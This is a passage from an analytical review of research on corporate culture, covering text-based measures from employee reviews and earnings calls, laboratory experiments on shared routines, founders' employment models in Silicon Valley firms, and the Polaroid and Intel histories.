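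To measure disagreement, Corritore and colleagues took the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of reviews. It is 0 if two reviews cover the same topics in the same proportions and 1 if they have no topic in common. For breadth, they used the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of the topics in a review. The formula is

breadth = 1 − ln(average Herfindahl index)

Suppose two organizations have four employees each. In one, two employees hold only belief A and two hold only belief B. Four of the six pairs have no belief in common, so disagreement is 4/6, or 0.67. Each person's Herfindahl index is 1² = 1, so breadth is 1. In the other, all four employees hold both beliefs equally, so disagreement is 0. Each person's index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so breadth is 1.69.

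Marchetti and Puranam would say that a company like the second one has a weaker culture than a company where everybody cared only about A, because breadth raises entropy. If breadth helps a company innovate, a study that uses the combined score could find that companies with strong cultures innovate less, even if agreement does no harm.

### Profitability, market value and patents

Corritore and colleagues applied their measures to 512,246 Glassdoor reviews of 492 publicly traded American companies, posted between January 2008 and July 2015. To get topics about culture, they trained their topic model on passages that contained the word "culture" or a synonym. The model produced 500 topics, which they used for every company. They included a company in a given quarter only if it had at least 25 reviews.

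They expected disagreement to make it harder for people to coordinate and so reduce return on assets. They expected breadth to help individuals combine ideas and so increase innovation. Their indicators of innovation were the number and quality of a company's patents, and Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of a company's assets with their value in the accounts. A high Tobin's Q suggests that investors expect the company to grow.

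Each analysis used a company's culture in one quarter to predict its results in the next. One set of regressions controlled for industry, quarter, company size and number of reviews. Another compared companies in the same industry and quarter, with similar sizes and numbers of reviews, that were on opposite sides of their industry's median for disagreement or breadth. This matching discarded most of the data, leaving 735 of 3,283 company-quarters for return on assets.

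| Outcome | Predictor | Change per standard deviation, full sample | Change per standard deviation, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (percentage points) | Disagreement | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| Tobin's Q | Breadth | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Number of patents (logarithm) | Breadth | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Citations of earlier patents (logarithm) | Breadth | 0.14 | 0.25 |

All these results were statistically significant. The difference of 0.33 points in return on assets is large compared with the average of 1.45%, but it is only 0.13 of a standard deviation because returns varied so much. In one model, a coefficient of 0.09 means roughly 10% more patents, while another model, designed for counts, implies about 32% more.

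The evidence on patent quality is weaker than it appears. Corritore and colleagues counted how many earlier patents each new one cited, because the new patents were too recent to measure by how many later patents cited them. A patent that cites many others might combine several fields, or it might be one more improvement to a familiar device.

When Corritore and colleagues included both measures together, disagreement was not related to growth or innovation, and breadth was not related to profitability. The lack of a link between disagreement and innovation counts against a simple trade-off in which each gain in agreement reduces creativity. If strong cultures suppressed innovation by making people agree, companies with more disagreement should have had more patents.

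This finding does not contradict March's simulation, in which disagreement helps an organization correct its false beliefs. A company can patent many inventions while being wrong about what its customers want. Patents are evidence of one kind of exploration, but weak evidence of how quickly a company changes its mind.

The two measures were also negatively correlated (−0.56). People who mention many topics are likely to have some in common, so breadth tends to reduce measured disagreement. Relatively few companies can have scored high on both measures or low on both, and those companies are the most useful for telling whether breadth and disagreement have separate effects.

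Corritore and colleagues could not establish that culture caused any of the results, since profits tend to persist from one quarter to the next, and they say explicitly that they do not make a strong causal claim. Following changes within each company would have been better, but the reviews varied too little over the period.

### When unsteady results weaken agreement

Corritore also studied how performance affects culture in his Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Essays on cultural heterogeneity and firm performance* (2018), which Sørensen co-supervised. In one essay, he used Glassdoor reviews of nearly 500 public companies to measure agreement among employees over time. He found evidence that volatile performance weakens their agreement about the most important norms in their work.

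This could happen at Linden and Corran, the invented firms that both earn 10% on average. Linden's employees see the same methods produce about 10% every year and have little reason to question them. Corran earns 22% and then loses 4%. Its sales staff may blame the loss on one policy and its engineers on another, and a new manager may drop both.

This is reverse causation, which Sørensen had recognized as a possible objection to his study. For example, suppose culture has no effect on volatility, but each extra unit of volatility lowers agreement by 0.5 units. Suppose volatility has a variance of 1, as do all the other influences on agreement combined. Agreement then has a variance of 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, and its covariance with volatility is −0.5. A researcher who used agreement to predict volatility would get a slope of −0.5/1.25, or −0.4, and might conclude that a strong culture steadies a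 company's results.

If culture also has a real effect, the estimate combines the two. Suppose each extra unit of agreement lowers volatility by 0.3 units, and everything else stays the same. The estimated slope would be −(0.3 + 0.5)/1.25, or −0.64, more than twice the true effect. Sørensen's estimates could therefore overstate how much steadier a company would become by strengthening its culture.

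Corritore's result is a weaker objection to the finding that the advantage of strong cultures faded in volatile industries. Reverse causation alone could explain this pattern only if unsteady results undermined agreement much less in volatile industries than in calm ones. A general finding that unsteady results weaken agreement is not evidence of that difference.

The result does suggest another explanation for the fading. Corritore's essay describes a cycle in which culture and performance affect each other. If they do, an upheaval in the industry could make a company's results erratic, which could divide its employees, and their disagreement could make the results even more erratic. The company would lose its steadiness because its culture had weakened, whereas in Sørensen's account the culture stays too strong.

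Repeated measurements could distinguish between these explanations. If Sørensen is right, employees should still agree after the industry has changed, and the companies where they agree most should be the slowest to change their methods. If the cycle is the main cause, agreement should fall first. *Set in Stone* found that firms with strong cultures tend to keep them over the following decade, which suggests that most cultures survive a few bad years.

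Agreement is also harder to measure from reviews during a crisis. After a bad quarter, some employees may write about layoffs and others about their everyday work, so their reviews would look less alike even if everyone still followed the same norms. This could explain part of the relation between volatility and agreement, especially if the topic model does not separate norms from news.

For another essay in his dissertation, Corritore followed teams of founders in a graduate course in which students tried to start companies. Teams that interpreted their early feedback as a sign of high performance later developed stronger norms. Because strong norms can also improve performance, he argues that early success could give a company a lasting advantage.

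The same process could also preserve a mistake. A team that does well because its product happens to suit the market may become more attached to everything it did, including habits that made no difference. Similarly, in Van den Steen's account, a founder's success makes employees more confident of her beliefs. A strong culture is therefore poor evidence of good norms, because the team might have enforced very different ones just as firmly had it succeeded with those. The effect may not be the same outside the classroom, though, since students on a course risk much less than people who have left their jobs to start a company.

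### The pandemic as a sudden change

The COVID-19 pandemic changed conditions in almost every industry within a few weeks. No company's culture could have caused it, so researchers who study it avoid one form of reverse causation, as long as they measure culture as it was before the pandemic.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Corporate Culture in Bad Times*, studied 2,894 American companies using transcripts of earnings calls, in which senior managers discuss their results with investors and analysts. They applied a topic model to 40,927 paragraphs about COVID-19 from 3,581 calls held between January 22 and April 30, 2020, to estimate how exposed each company was to the pandemic and how it had responded.

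Companies with strong cultures outperformed those without, even though the pandemic badly harmed their operations. They were also more likely to support their communities, move more work online and develop new products. Li and colleagues conclude that corporate culture is an asset that helps a company deal with unforeseeable events.

This is evidence against the claim that strong cultures always reduce performance under change. It also counts against the idea that such companies can only repeat old routines, since many seem to have tried something new. However, the information about their responses came from what executives told investors, and an executive in April 2020 had good reason to mention a new online service whether or not it later attracted customers.

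The pandemic was also an unusually easy change to notice. A restaurant owner whose dining room had closed by law did not need months of sales figures to see it. In many industries, companies struggle to recognize that a decline is permanent while they can still plausibly blame something temporary. A typewriter maker, for example, could blame a bad year on the economy and believe that customers would return. The results for 2020 show how companies performed once everyone knew that something had changed. A strong culture might help at that stage by making it easier for people to work together, but the results are much weaker evidence of whether companies with strong cultures would have noticed a gradual change in time.

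Many companies could also adapt without giving up their basic assumptions. A restaurant chain that switched to deliveries still assumed that people wanted its food, and it could expect its dining rooms to reopen. The switch required a great deal of first-order learning, but not necessarily any second-order learning. A company would need second-order learning to accept that its main product was obsolete.

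Something else may have caused both the cultures and the results. For example, good managers might build a strong culture in ordinary times and also make better decisions in an emergency. Li and colleagues compared how well companies performed, so their finding also does not show whether strong-culture companies had less variable results than others.

Employee reviews written during the pandemic show why it matters when culture is measured. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Companies Are Winning on Culture During COVID-19* reports that employees gave their leaders high marks for communication and integrity in the first six months, even though half of American employees were working from home in April 2020. A researcher who measured culture from reviews that summer would partly be measuring how employees felt about their company's response to the pandemic. If successful companies also treated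 their staff better, culture would appear to explain their success.

### Repeating Sørensen's test with text

There appears to be no direct replication of Sørensen's 2002 study, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that relates the strength of a company's culture, measured from text, to the variance of its performance. Corritore and colleagues describe Sørensen's evidence for the effect of volatility as inconsistent, which makes the lack of a replication more important. The central finding about reliability still depends on a single set of executives' ratings.

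Analysing text could remove several weaknesses of that study. A researcher could measure agreement before each period of results and update the measure as employees came and went. Scoring disagreement and breadth separately would show which of them matters for reliability, and the topics would show whether people agreed about being careful or about trying new things. The researcher could calculate the variance in performance from the company's accounts, then use Sørensen's second equation to test whether the effect of agreement changed with the industry's volatility.

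The existing samples are less suitable for this than their size suggests. Only about 6,500 of the companies in Marchetti and Puranam's sample are public and so have to publish accounts. Corritore and colleagues used more reviews per company, but their 3,283 company-quarters cover 492 companies, an average of fewer than seven quarters each. A variance calculated from seven quarters is very imprecise, and it also includes seasonal changes unrelated to culture, such as the rise in a toy shop's profits every Christmas. A replication would need to remove these seasonal changes and follow the companies for much longer.

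## Laboratory experiments on shared routines and changed conditions

In company data, it is hard to tell whether a strong culture produced good results or good results produced the culture. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding which routine people learn, or which people succeed, before conditions change. However, the groups in these experiments are tiny and work together for a single session instead of for years.

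According to the argument that strong cultures slow learning, members who agree develop shared routines, these routines bring success, success makes the members persist in them when conditions change, and this persistence then costs them money. Three experiments from between 1996 and 2003 each test part of this argument.

### A private vocabulary meets an outsider

Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), treated a shared vocabulary as a simple kind of culture. They gave pairs of students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the "manager", learned which eight pictures to describe and in what order, and the other, the "employee", had to pick them out in that order. The two swapped roles after every round. Faster pairs earned more. Each student received 80 cents for a round that took 60 seconds and 20 cents for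 one that took 240.

The first descriptions were long. One pair began by describing three people, two computers, the men's ties and the woman's short blond hair, but after several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor whose class they were both taking. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

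Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs. The manager from one pair described the pictures to their usual employee and to a new one from the other pair, who knew the pictures well but had different names for them. In one session, the manager's description mentioned Uday Rao, whom the new employee didn't know, so the manager had to start again with another description.

Across 11 sessions, the average time rose from 48 seconds to 130 after the merger. Rounds averaged 52 seconds in the last five before the merger and 111 in the first five after it, and performance worsened in every session. Even the familiar employees slowed down, to 114 seconds in the first merged round, because they had to wait through explanations they didn't need. The average fell to 61 seconds in the last five rounds. Group size does not explain the delay, since five control groups that had three members from the start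 were as fast as the original pairs.

Participants underestimated how much trouble the merger would cause. Beforehand, they looked at both pairs' past times and predicted the merged group's time over its ten rounds. The average forecast was 69 seconds and the average result was 86, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. Afterwards, participants tended to blame one another. Employees who had joined a new manager rated that manager's ability at 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their old partner, although Weber and Camerer had chosen at random which pair took over the other.

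The experiment shows that a shared code loses some of its value when a group's membership changes. The task stayed the same and "PowerPoint" was as accurate a name after the merger as before, so nobody had to give up a false belief. The experiment is closer to the mergers that Elliott and colleagues modeled than to the outdated beliefs in March's simulation.

The merged groups also did much better than beginners. They took about half as long as new pairs in their first round and reached about 80 seconds by their fourth, whereas new pairs still took 95 seconds in their tenth. A code developed with somebody else was apparently no worse than no code, though some of the merged groups' advantage must have come from knowing the pictures. The advantage of having developed a code shrank but did not become a disadvantage, as in Sørensen's results for volatile industries.

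Weber and Camerer suggest that a merger may be harder for firms whose private language is more efficient. This would be a small-scale version of the claim that stronger cultures suffer more under change, but they reported only averages across all the sessions, not whether the fastest pairs slowed down most. They consider the experiment a conservative test because real cultures contain far more than names for pictures. But real companies can also prepare for a merger, for example by giving employees a few minutes to talk first, as a couple of participants requested before the merged rounds began.

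### Successful firms after deregulation

In the merger experiment, the old methods would have kept working if the partners had stayed together. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied a change that made the methods themselves less effective. They began with company records from the US airline and trucking industries. Regulators had controlled prices and the entry of new firms in both industries for about four decades, until airlines were deregulated in 1978 and trucking in 1980.

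The records covered 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before deregulation and five years after. Audia and colleagues measured past success by comparing each firm's return on sales with the industry's median. They measured persistence using seven ratios, such as marketing expenses per mile. The less these ratios varied in the five years after deregulation, the more persistent they considered the firm.

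Firms that had been more successful changed less. An increase of one standard deviation in past success was associated with an increase in persistence of 0.83 standard deviations among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies. Firms that persisted more had larger falls in performance. The coefficient was −0.82 for airlines and −0.13 for trucking companies, and the trucking result was only borderline significant.

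The evidence that persistence hurt performance is weaker than it looks from these coefficients. Audia and colleagues measured the change in performance as a firm's results after deregulation minus its results before. A firm that had been lucky before deregulation would therefore tend to show a fall, whatever it did next. Because successful firms were also more persistent, persistence would appear to have caused the fall.

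The equation for the change in performance did not include past success, but a rough correction is possible for trucking. Persistence had a correlation of −0.12 with the change in performance and 0.25 with past success, and past success had a correlation of −0.44 with the change. Holding past success constant gives

(−0.12 − 0.25 × (−0.44)) / √((1 − 0.25²) × (1 − 0.44²)) ≈ −0.01

so the apparent cost of persistence almost disappears. Among the airlines, past success and persistence were so closely related, with a correlation of 0.68, that 25 firms are too few to separate their effects.

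The measure of persistence is also imperfect. An airline that adopted an excellent new strategy right after deregulation and kept it would count as persistent, while one that changed strategy every year would count as adaptable.

### Assigning success in a simulated company

Audia and colleagues then ran a computer simulation in which they could influence who succeeded. They asked 168 final-year university students to play the founder of a mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. In the first eight years, when the government limited competition, a company could grow by rapidly expanding its advertising and sales force. In the last five, after deregulation and as market growth slowed, this strategy became much less effective, and price cuts and alliances with other companies worked better.

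To create different levels of success, the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and gave two groups more detailed advice about strategy. After deregulation, students with more past success were more likely to keep expanding their advertising and sales force. The standardized coefficient for past success was 0.40, between the coefficients for airlines and trucking.

Persistent players also had much larger falls in profit, with a coefficient of −0.74. But the designers had written the formulas that made the old strategy less effective, so this result was almost inevitable. The simulation is much better evidence that success causes persistence than that persistence reduces profits in real industries.

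Even the effect of success is not entirely clear, because players received the advice as the founder's own thoughts about what would work in the future. They may have kept following it because it was detailed and seemed authoritative, rather than because they had succeeded. The experiment could have separated these explanations by giving everyone the same advice and letting chance determine their early profits. Authoritative advice and success also occur together in many companies, where employees inherit both a founder's instructions and the success that followed from them.

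The researchers tested seven possible reasons for persistence. Shortly after deregulation, they asked players how satisfied they were, how confident they were in the current strategy, what market share they were aiming for and how sure they were of reaching it (their self-efficacy). They also recorded what information players bought, including advice from executives who had supported the founder and from others who had questioned his judgment.

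| Possible reason | Correlation with past success | Correlation with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with results | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Confidence in current strategy | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Higher goals | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Total information sought | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Advice from supporters | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Advice from critics | −0.18 | −0.11 |

When the researchers added all seven to the equation, the coefficient on past success fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. They concluded that all but two, the total amount of information and the advice from supporters, helped explain persistence. Goals had the strongest correlation with persistence. Successful players aimed for a larger market share and tried to reach it with the method they already knew.

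Success made players slightly less likely to consult critics, though it did not reduce how much information they sought overall. Audia and colleagues treat this avoidance of critics as an important cause of persistence, but the evidence for it is less direct. Consulting critics correlated only weakly with persistence, and a large effect appeared only in an equation that also included advice from supporters. Players who bought one kind of advice usually bought the other, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Players who had already decided to keep advertising might also have seen no point in paying for a critic's opinion.

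Most players knew that conditions had changed. They received official notice of deregulation one year in advance, and when asked at the end whether the regulator's decisions had affected the whole industry, they gave an average answer of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Players who were more aware of the change did not persist any less with the strategy that depended on the old conditions, so noticing the change was evidently not enough to make them revise it.

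These results concern individuals, since each student worked alone behind a partition. A successful player had no colleagues who could share or challenge her confidence.

### A routine that two people share

In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo tested whether pairs of players keep a routine after it stops being the best one. They used Target the Two, a card game that Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan invented to study how routines form in organizations.

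The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Two players hold one card each, and the other four cards lie on the board, two of them face down. The players take turns swapping their card for one on the board, or passing, until one of them puts the two of hearts on a space called the target. They may not talk. One player can replace the card on the target only with a card of the same suit, and the other player only with a card of the same number.

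If the four of clubs is on the target, the suit player can replace it with the two of clubs, which the number player then replaces with the two of hearts. Alternatively, the number player can put down the four of hearts, and the suit player can finish with the two of hearts. The two routes give the players different jobs. Of the 120 starting positions that allow both, the first route is quicker in 54, the second is quicker in 54, and they are equally quick in 12.

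Thirty pairs began with 15 hands that favored the first route, and another 30 began with 15 that favored the second. All then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands, and earned more if they used fewer moves. The two groups played these hands very differently. In some hands where the first route was the obvious choice, almost all the pairs whose early hands had favored it used it, but most of the others still took the second.

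Egidi and Narduzzo classified 27 pairs as routinized, meaning that they used the route they had learned first for nearly every hand. Bonini and Egidi (1999), in *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior*, counted only 10 routinized pairs in the same experiment, presumably because they used a stricter definition. The researchers had chosen which route each pair learned first, so the difference between the groups must be due to that early experience and not to the players' preferences.

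This persistence seems to have done little or no harm to the pairs' performance. Routinized pairs used about six moves per hand, and so did pairs who switched successfully between the routes. Flexible players could misread each other. If the suit player picked up a face-up card, his partner might not know whether he needed it or was putting down a card for her to use. Pairs who always took the same route needed extra moves on some hands, but they made up for these by avoiding this confusion.

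The change in conditions was mild, however. The cards went from favoring one route to favoring neither, so a pair with a fixed routine still had the better route about half the time. Pairs that kept their routine would have done worse if all the later hands had favored the other route.

The players' rigidity may also have had little to do with sharing a routine. Bonini and Egidi point out that people who solve problems alone also keep using familiar methods when those methods no longer suit the situation. The best evidence that sharing a routine was itself an obstacle comes from eight pairs in which only one partner discovered the second route. That player could not use it while the other kept to the old job. In a company, the player could at least have explained the idea to the other.

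### Agreement as the missing treatment

None of the three experiments compares groups that agree with groups that don't. All of Weber and Camerer's pairs developed a shared vocabulary, Audia and colleagues' students worked alone, and both partners in each of Egidi and Narduzzo's pairs learned from the same hands. The experiments therefore don't test whether agreement itself makes people slower to change their minds, which is the most important step in the argument about culture. They also don't test whether agreement makes results steadier, or whether that benefit fades when conditions change.

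Researchers could adapt the card game to test how agreement affects learning. They could teach both partners in some pairs the same route and the partners in other pairs different routes, then deal only hands that favor one of the two. March's simulation suggests that pairs taught different routes would have an advantage over pairs taught only the wrong one, because one partner would already know the right route. But partners taught different routes might waste so many moves misunderstanding each other that they still did worse.

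Such an experiment would test only the effects of consensus. In the picture task and the card game, participants earned money for working quickly or using few moves, and Audia and colleagues told their students to aim for a 25% market share. No group had a norm that its members enforced on one another. A student who annoyed her partner could also leave at the end of the session, but at a company like Harrow, where fitters object if a colleague skips a check, someone who tried a new method would risk the disapproval of people she had to work with the next day.

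## Company histories: how founding beliefs persist and what changing them costs

The players in those experiments had known their routines for a few hours at most. A founder's beliefs can guide a company for decades, partly because, as Van den Steen argued, founders tend to hire people who agree with them. Researchers have to follow real companies over time to learn how often they give up such beliefs and how much doing so harms them.

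### Founders' models of employment

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s until June 2001. The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with an organizational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, describe how the team classified founders from these interviews. Founders differed on why employees would stay (interesting work, love of the company or money) and how to choose them (for their skills, long-term potential or cultural fit). They also differed on how to control the work (through colleagues and a common culture, professional standards, formal procedures or direct supervision). Of the 36 possible combinations, five accounted for more than half of the founders.

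For example, a founder might have said that she wanted her firm to feel like a family, that she hired people who would get on with their colleagues, and that she trusted them to keep one another up to standard. The researchers would have coded her answers as love, fit and control by colleagues, a combination they called the commitment model.

The table covers 156 firms from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006). The last column counts the firms whose chief executive later described the same type of model as the founder had.

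| Founder's model | Why employees stay | How the firm chooses them | What controls the work | Firms | Same type later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |
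| Other combinations | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

Overall, 60% of the firms stayed in the same category. But some of the 48 firms in the last row had switched from one unusual combination to another, and about half of all the firms had changed on at least one of the three questions. Twelve firms moved from engineering to bureaucracy, the most common move between the five main models. No commitment firm became a bureaucracy.

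The commitment model is the closest of the five to a strong culture because companies that follow it select people for fit and rely on them to correct each other. However, the researchers recorded only what founders and chief executives believed and did not measure how many employees agreed with them.

The coding may also have hidden some changes. The researchers coded ambiguous answers as interesting work, skills and control by colleagues, which together make up the engineering model. If a founder and a later chief executive both gave vague answers, their firm would appear to have kept that model even if it had changed.

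Other changes may not have been real. Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 64% showed no change on any of the three questions, compared with 24% of firms where someone else had taken over. New leaders often change how a firm treats its staff, but part of this gap may arise because two people can describe the same firm differently.

### Staff departures after a change of model

Baron and colleagues had turnover figures for 101 of the firms, where about 13% of employees left in an average year. They related turnover to the number of questions, from zero to three, on which the chief executive's model differed from the founder's. Their simplest equation is

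√(turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of differences

Baron and colleagues' regression predicts turnover of about 7% a year with no differences, 11% with one, 15% with two and 21% with three. The gap between a firm that changed nothing and one that changed everything is about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues give it as 3.92 points, but they squared the effect of the change without first adding the constant, 2.594. The relationship was almost as strong when they allowed for the firm's age, size, industry and other characteristics.

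The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. Each additional difference from the founder's model was associated with a drop of 4.6 percentage points in the share of staff with at least five years' service. Replacing the chief executive had no clear effect on turnover once the researchers controlled for changes of model.

Higher employee turnover also went with slower revenue growth among the 54 firms with complete data. According to the published coefficients, a firm expected to have revenue of $15.9 million would have had about $12.9 million if its turnover had been ten percentage points higher.

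Baron and colleagues did not know when each firm had changed its model, so high turnover may have led to the change. A chief executive who keeps losing engineers might well try a different way of managing them. They searched their interviews for such cases and found none, but many interviewees had described changes of culture as divisive.

### The risk of failure

Hannan and colleagues compared firms by their model at the time of the interviews and then counted which ones failed afterwards, which makes the order of events clearer. Of 154 firms, 28 failed, meaning that they closed, vanished without a trace or sold themselves in what press reports described as a failure. The people who classified these sales did not know the firms' models.

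Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's chance of failing at any given moment. If a firm that kept its model had a 10% chance of failing over the period, a similar firm that changed its model would have had about a 29% chance. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no noticeable difference if the model stayed the same.

The estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 1.2 to about nine times the hazard. There is reasonable evidence that firms that changed were more likely to fail, but how much more likely remains very uncertain.

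Among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, those that had changed their model without hiring an outside chief executive grew about 5% more slowly in market value each month. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a firm that had kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had not. But their equation also implies that such a lead shrinks slightly every month, and including this reduces the ratio to about 3.6. Changing the model had no significant effect on a firm's chance of going public.

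None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed, and at any given time they were about three times as likely as engineering firms to go public. This is encouraging evidence for strong cultures, but the study had only 11 such firms. If every firm in the study had the same 18% chance of failing, a group of 11 would have no failures about one time in ten. After going public, commitment firms grew no faster than engineering firms, while star firms grew about 6% a month faster.

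Even when a firm changed its model before it failed, the change may not have caused the failure. A firm whose product isn't selling may abandon the founder's model to save money, then close two years later because the product still isn't selling. Hannan and colleagues counter that firms that had changed their model were worth about as much as the others on their first day of trading. If the change had been a symptom of deeper trouble, investors should have valued those firms lower from the start. But this evidence covers only firms healthy enough to go public, and investors may take months to discover a problem that insiders already know about.

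The study could also have missed some of the harm from keeping a model. A firm that closed in its third year because the founder refused to change would have been gone before the researchers arrived.

### Culture scores over two decades

The typical firm in the Stanford project was only about six years old at the first visit. *Set in Stone* examines how culture persists in larger and older companies, using 55,377 yearly culture scores for 6,917 public companies from 2002 to 2021. A computer program counted language associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in the question-and-answer part of earnings calls. The researchers added each company's scores for the five values and called its culture strong if the total was high.

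The score uses "strong" in another sense. It does not measure how much employees agree or whether they enforce anything. Tolland, the lift maker whose staff know what management values but ignore it, could score very high if its executives talked about quality often enough.

The scores were very stable. When the researchers sorted companies into four groups by score, the groups moved closer together over the next ten years but remained clearly different. Lasting differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, chief executives for 13% and the year for 1%. For sales, lasting differences between companies accounted for 63% of the variation. Among chief executives who had moved between companies, their own influence accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

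But the 86% includes every lasting difference between companies, not just their founders' beliefs. A hospital chain may mention quality in every call, and a software company innovation, because of what they sell.

A better test of the founding influence is whether a company's score when it went public predicts its later scores. A company that scored one standard deviation higher at that point scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years, and this link hardly weakened with time. The link still held when the researchers left out years in which a founder was chief executive or on the board, though it then faded somewhat over time. But the average company was almost 18 years old when it went public, so its "initial" culture could reflect much that had happened since its founding.

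To look further back, the researchers collected biographies of founders. Companies had higher scores if their founders had ancestors from countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with uncertainty, or grew up in racially diverse counties. Scores were lower if there was a recession when the founder turned 24, the age at which the researchers estimate a career begins. *Set in Stone* argues that these effects are probably causal because nobody selects a founder. But founders' childhoods were not randomly assigned. A diverse county may also have had better schools or different employers, which could have influenced the kind of company a founder later started.

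Companies also seem to choose leaders who fit their culture. The researchers estimated chief executives' attitudes to uncertainty from the countries where their surnames were most common among immigrants, a crude method for any individual. Across 2,942 changes of chief executive, companies with higher culture scores tended to appoint people estimated to be less comfortable with uncertainty. Chief executives who did not match the company were more likely to be gone within three years. This fits Van den Steen's account of how founding beliefs outlast the founder.

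Large acquisitions, financial distress, accounting fraud and new chief executives changed the scores surprisingly little. *Set in Stone* gives the example of Uber, where Dara Khosrowshahi replaced the founder, Travis Kalanick, and set out to change an aggressive culture. A year later, he acknowledged that progress was much slower than he had hoped.

A volatile environment might weaken a culture more than any single shock. *Set in Stone* cites research by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who compared societies using climate records from the years 500 to 1900. Traditions persisted more where the climate had been similar from one generation to the next, presumably because what had worked for parents still worked for their children. If companies behave the same way, this is another reason to expect weakened cultures in Sørensen's volatile industries.

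Stable scores also aren't evidence that a company learns slowly. An executive could talk about teamwork and quality for 20 years while the company replaced its main product twice. Histories of individual companies show more closely what managers believed about their business.

### Polaroid's belief in film

Edwin Land founded Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, on the belief that companies should create consumer markets around scientific inventions, according to Reference for Business, an online collection of company profiles. Market research seemed to have little value, since customers could hardly ask for something nobody had invented yet. The belief served Polaroid well. Its sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Technology & Strategy*, Davies's lecture slides for an MIT course.

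Another belief, that film was where the profits were, came from Polaroid's experience. The company originally made money on both cameras and film. It then cut camera prices so that more people would buy film, and film became extremely profitable. Managers came to see this as a fact about photography and not just a successful policy. One said of the profits that "none of it is in the hardware", a remark Davies quotes from research by Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti.

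Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied how such beliefs affected Polaroid's response to digital photography in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. Polaroid started work on electronic imaging in the early 1980s and had a prototype digital camera by 1992, but did not put one on sale until 1996. Its managers believed that all the profit was in film, so a camera that needed no film made little sense to them. Selling it successfully would have required cheap electronics, rapid product development and different ways of reaching customers, all areas where Polaroid remained weak.

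Land's faith in invention encouraged Polaroid to explore digital imaging, but the company's belief in making money from film discouraged it from building a business around what it found. Polaroid learned a great deal about the technology without revising that belief. Rodan had a similar concern about companies that allow many experiments, but only on questions that don't challenge their main beliefs.

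Polaroid's belief in film may have lasted for the reason Van den Steen gave. Its managers had watched film succeed for decades but had never seen how the company would have done if it had kept trying to profit from cameras.

Polaroid's belief in film may not have been the only reason it went bankrupt in 2001. *Why some technical decisions are too important to leave to engineers* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2008) presents research by Kamal Munir, who argues that the celebrated SX-70 camera of 1972 did Polaroid huge organizational and strategic harm. *Polaroid*, a student essay from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, points to the failure of Polavision, the company's instant home-movie system. Managers who remembered that expensive failure could have been cautious about digital cameras even if they had no firm views about film.

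The belief was also not obviously foolish. Selling digital cameras was a hard business with many competitors, and phones later replaced most of the cameras. If Polaroid had switched entirely to digital cameras in 1992, it might have survived longer or gone bankrupt sooner.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel was just as attached to its original product. It was the first company to succeed with DRAM, a type of computer memory chip. Burgelman (1991) writes in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that Intel had long viewed itself as "the DRAM company". By the end of the 1970s, about a dozen competitors had caught up. But Andy Grove, Intel's president during the crisis that followed, recalled in a passage reproduced by the business website Commoncog that people still associated memory chips with Intel.

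*Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes how Intel's senior managers had to decide at the end of 1984 whether to leave the DRAM business. In 1985 they decided to leave. According to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Intel's earnings fell to one cent per share that year, and in 1986 it lost $173 million, laid off staff and closed plants.

Grove later recalled how he overcame his own attachment to memory chips. He asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said the newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Imagining a newcomer seems to have given Grove and Moore some of the benefit that real newcomers bring in March's simulation, though the story is Grove's own and reflects well on both men.

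Intel differed from Polaroid in several ways unrelated to how open-minded its managers were, including that it already had a replacement for its old business. Rumelt notes that the decision was easier because microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, were profitable and growing. Polaroid's managers would have had to give up a profitable product for one that had not yet earned anything.

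Intel also had evidence against its founding belief in its own accounts, because it was losing money on memory chips. Polaroid's accounts supported its old view until late in the process, since film still earned good money while digital photography was developing.

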